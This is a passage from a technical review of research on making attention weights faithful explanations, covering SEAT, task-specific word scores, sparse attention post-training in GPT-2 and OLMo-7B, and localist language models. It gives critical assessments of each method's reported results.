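The penalty also made the output depend more on the attention weights. On SST, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points in the ordinary network and by 18.0 points in the network with the penalty. The penalty reduced performance without shuffling only from 84.2 to 83.5. Attaching the embedding to the hidden state made little difference on SST. Preliminary tests with two or three recurrent layers gave mixed results, and Tutek and Šnajder warn that their methods are not foolproof.

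Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, pursued almost the opposite goal of keeping explanations the same after minor changes, such as replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible". In one example, these replacements changed an ordinary model's prediction from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive, while their model's prediction remained 98.9% negative. Their method learns substitute attention weights that must preserve the original predictions, highlight mostly the same top words, and leave the prediction nearly unchanged when the weights are perturbed.

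Stable explanations are useful, but these conditions do not make them faithful. If the original attention highlights the wrong words, the substitute has to highlight most of them too. Hu and colleagues also describe the ideal as a prediction that no perturbation of the weights can change, but then the weights would have no influence on the output and could not explain it.

### Adding a score for each word

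Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a score $s_i$ that depends only on the word itself and not on its context. The weighted sum becomes

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

They tested this on five text classification tasks with five encoders, including BERT. This time they removed words from the text, not hidden states, and measured what share they had to remove before the decision changed. With additive attention and the simplest version of the score, this share fell from 44% to 39% when they ranked words by attention weight, and from 32% to 17% when they ranked them by the weight multiplied by its gradient.

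Most of the difference follows from the formula, in which the new score is a second factor in each word's contribution but is not part of the attention weight. The gradient of the logit with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $s_i(\theta \cdot h_i)$, so multiplying the weight by its gradient includes the score. Raw attention became slightly worse at finding the single most important word. Removing its top word changed 7.3% of decisions, compared with 8.4% before. The design therefore improves explanations that combine attention with gradients, but does little for ordinary attention maps.

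Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that their method usually needed fewer removals than word omission and two gradient methods. But they applied those methods to models without the new score, so differences between the models may explain part of the advantage.

### Sparse attention in language models

These experiments mostly used small classifiers. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in language models that had already finished their normal training. They gave every connection between two tokens a gate $A_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1, so a head outputs

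$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to a chosen target.

In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, only 0.22% of the connections remained open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The average head in GPT-2 had far fewer than one open connection per token, so most heads had no open connections at most positions. Heads can therefore turn off, as they can with gated attention, and attention to the first token almost disappeared after the early layers.

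In a small model trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers, sparse attention made the method recognisable. Each digit of the answer attended to the digits it had to add, and a second layer attended to the carried digit only when there was one. An ordinary model solved the same problems but spread its attention across nearly all the tokens.

Draye and colleagues tested how many heads the language models needed by switching off all but the most important ones. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse version's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

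These tests are causal, but they measure the importance of heads and connections in short, artificial prompts. Draye and colleagues did not test whether the remaining attention weights correctly rank the input words, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

The gates also give a weaker guarantee than hard selection does. A closed gate blocks a token's value vector, but softmax calculates the weights before the gates act, so the token can still reduce the weights of other tokens. An open connection can also carry information from several words.

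The sparse model may not explain the original one either. On two tasks, only 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The individual connections overlapped by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. A developer who wants explanations of the model in use would have to deploy the sparse version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's limitation. Draye and colleagues leave open whether training large models this way from the start would work better.

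### Localist language models

*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) encourages attention to stay within phrases. The method splits a text into blocks wherever neighbouring tokens have dissimilar vectors, and penalises attention between distant blocks during training. In the preferred version, the penalty is close to zero in the early layers and rises steeply towards the last.

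Diederich fine-tuned the same small GPT-2 on a single book and repeated the training from five random seeds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. "Block attention" is the share of attention that follows the block structure:

| Version | Perplexity | Block attention |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.57 | 0.119 |
| Penalty concentrated in the last layers | 7.87 | 0.194 |
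| Equal penalty in all layers | 9.27 | 0.509 |

The preferred version raised perplexity by only 4%, but it changed attention very little, and more than 80% of its attention still did not follow the blocks. When Diederich used fixed blocks of five tokens instead, perplexity rose to about 49.5.

Diederich calls the block measure "fidelity", but it describes the pattern of attention, not whether that pattern explains the output. Diederich argues that the maps are faithful because attention is part of the model's calculation. But ordinary attention is also part of the calculation, and the penalty doesn't remove the effects of value vectors, mixing across positions or the residual stream. Diederich did not run an erasure test.

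The risk appears in one of the paper's own examples, a sentence about a neural network that detects suspicious activity in a brain scan. The final full stop gave 58.4% of its last-layer attention to the opening block, "The neural network". Diederich concludes that the model based its "safety decision" mainly on the subject of the sentence. But that block contains the first token, which is GPT-2's usual attention sink. In the unmodified model, the first token receives a similar share on average, whatever the word is.
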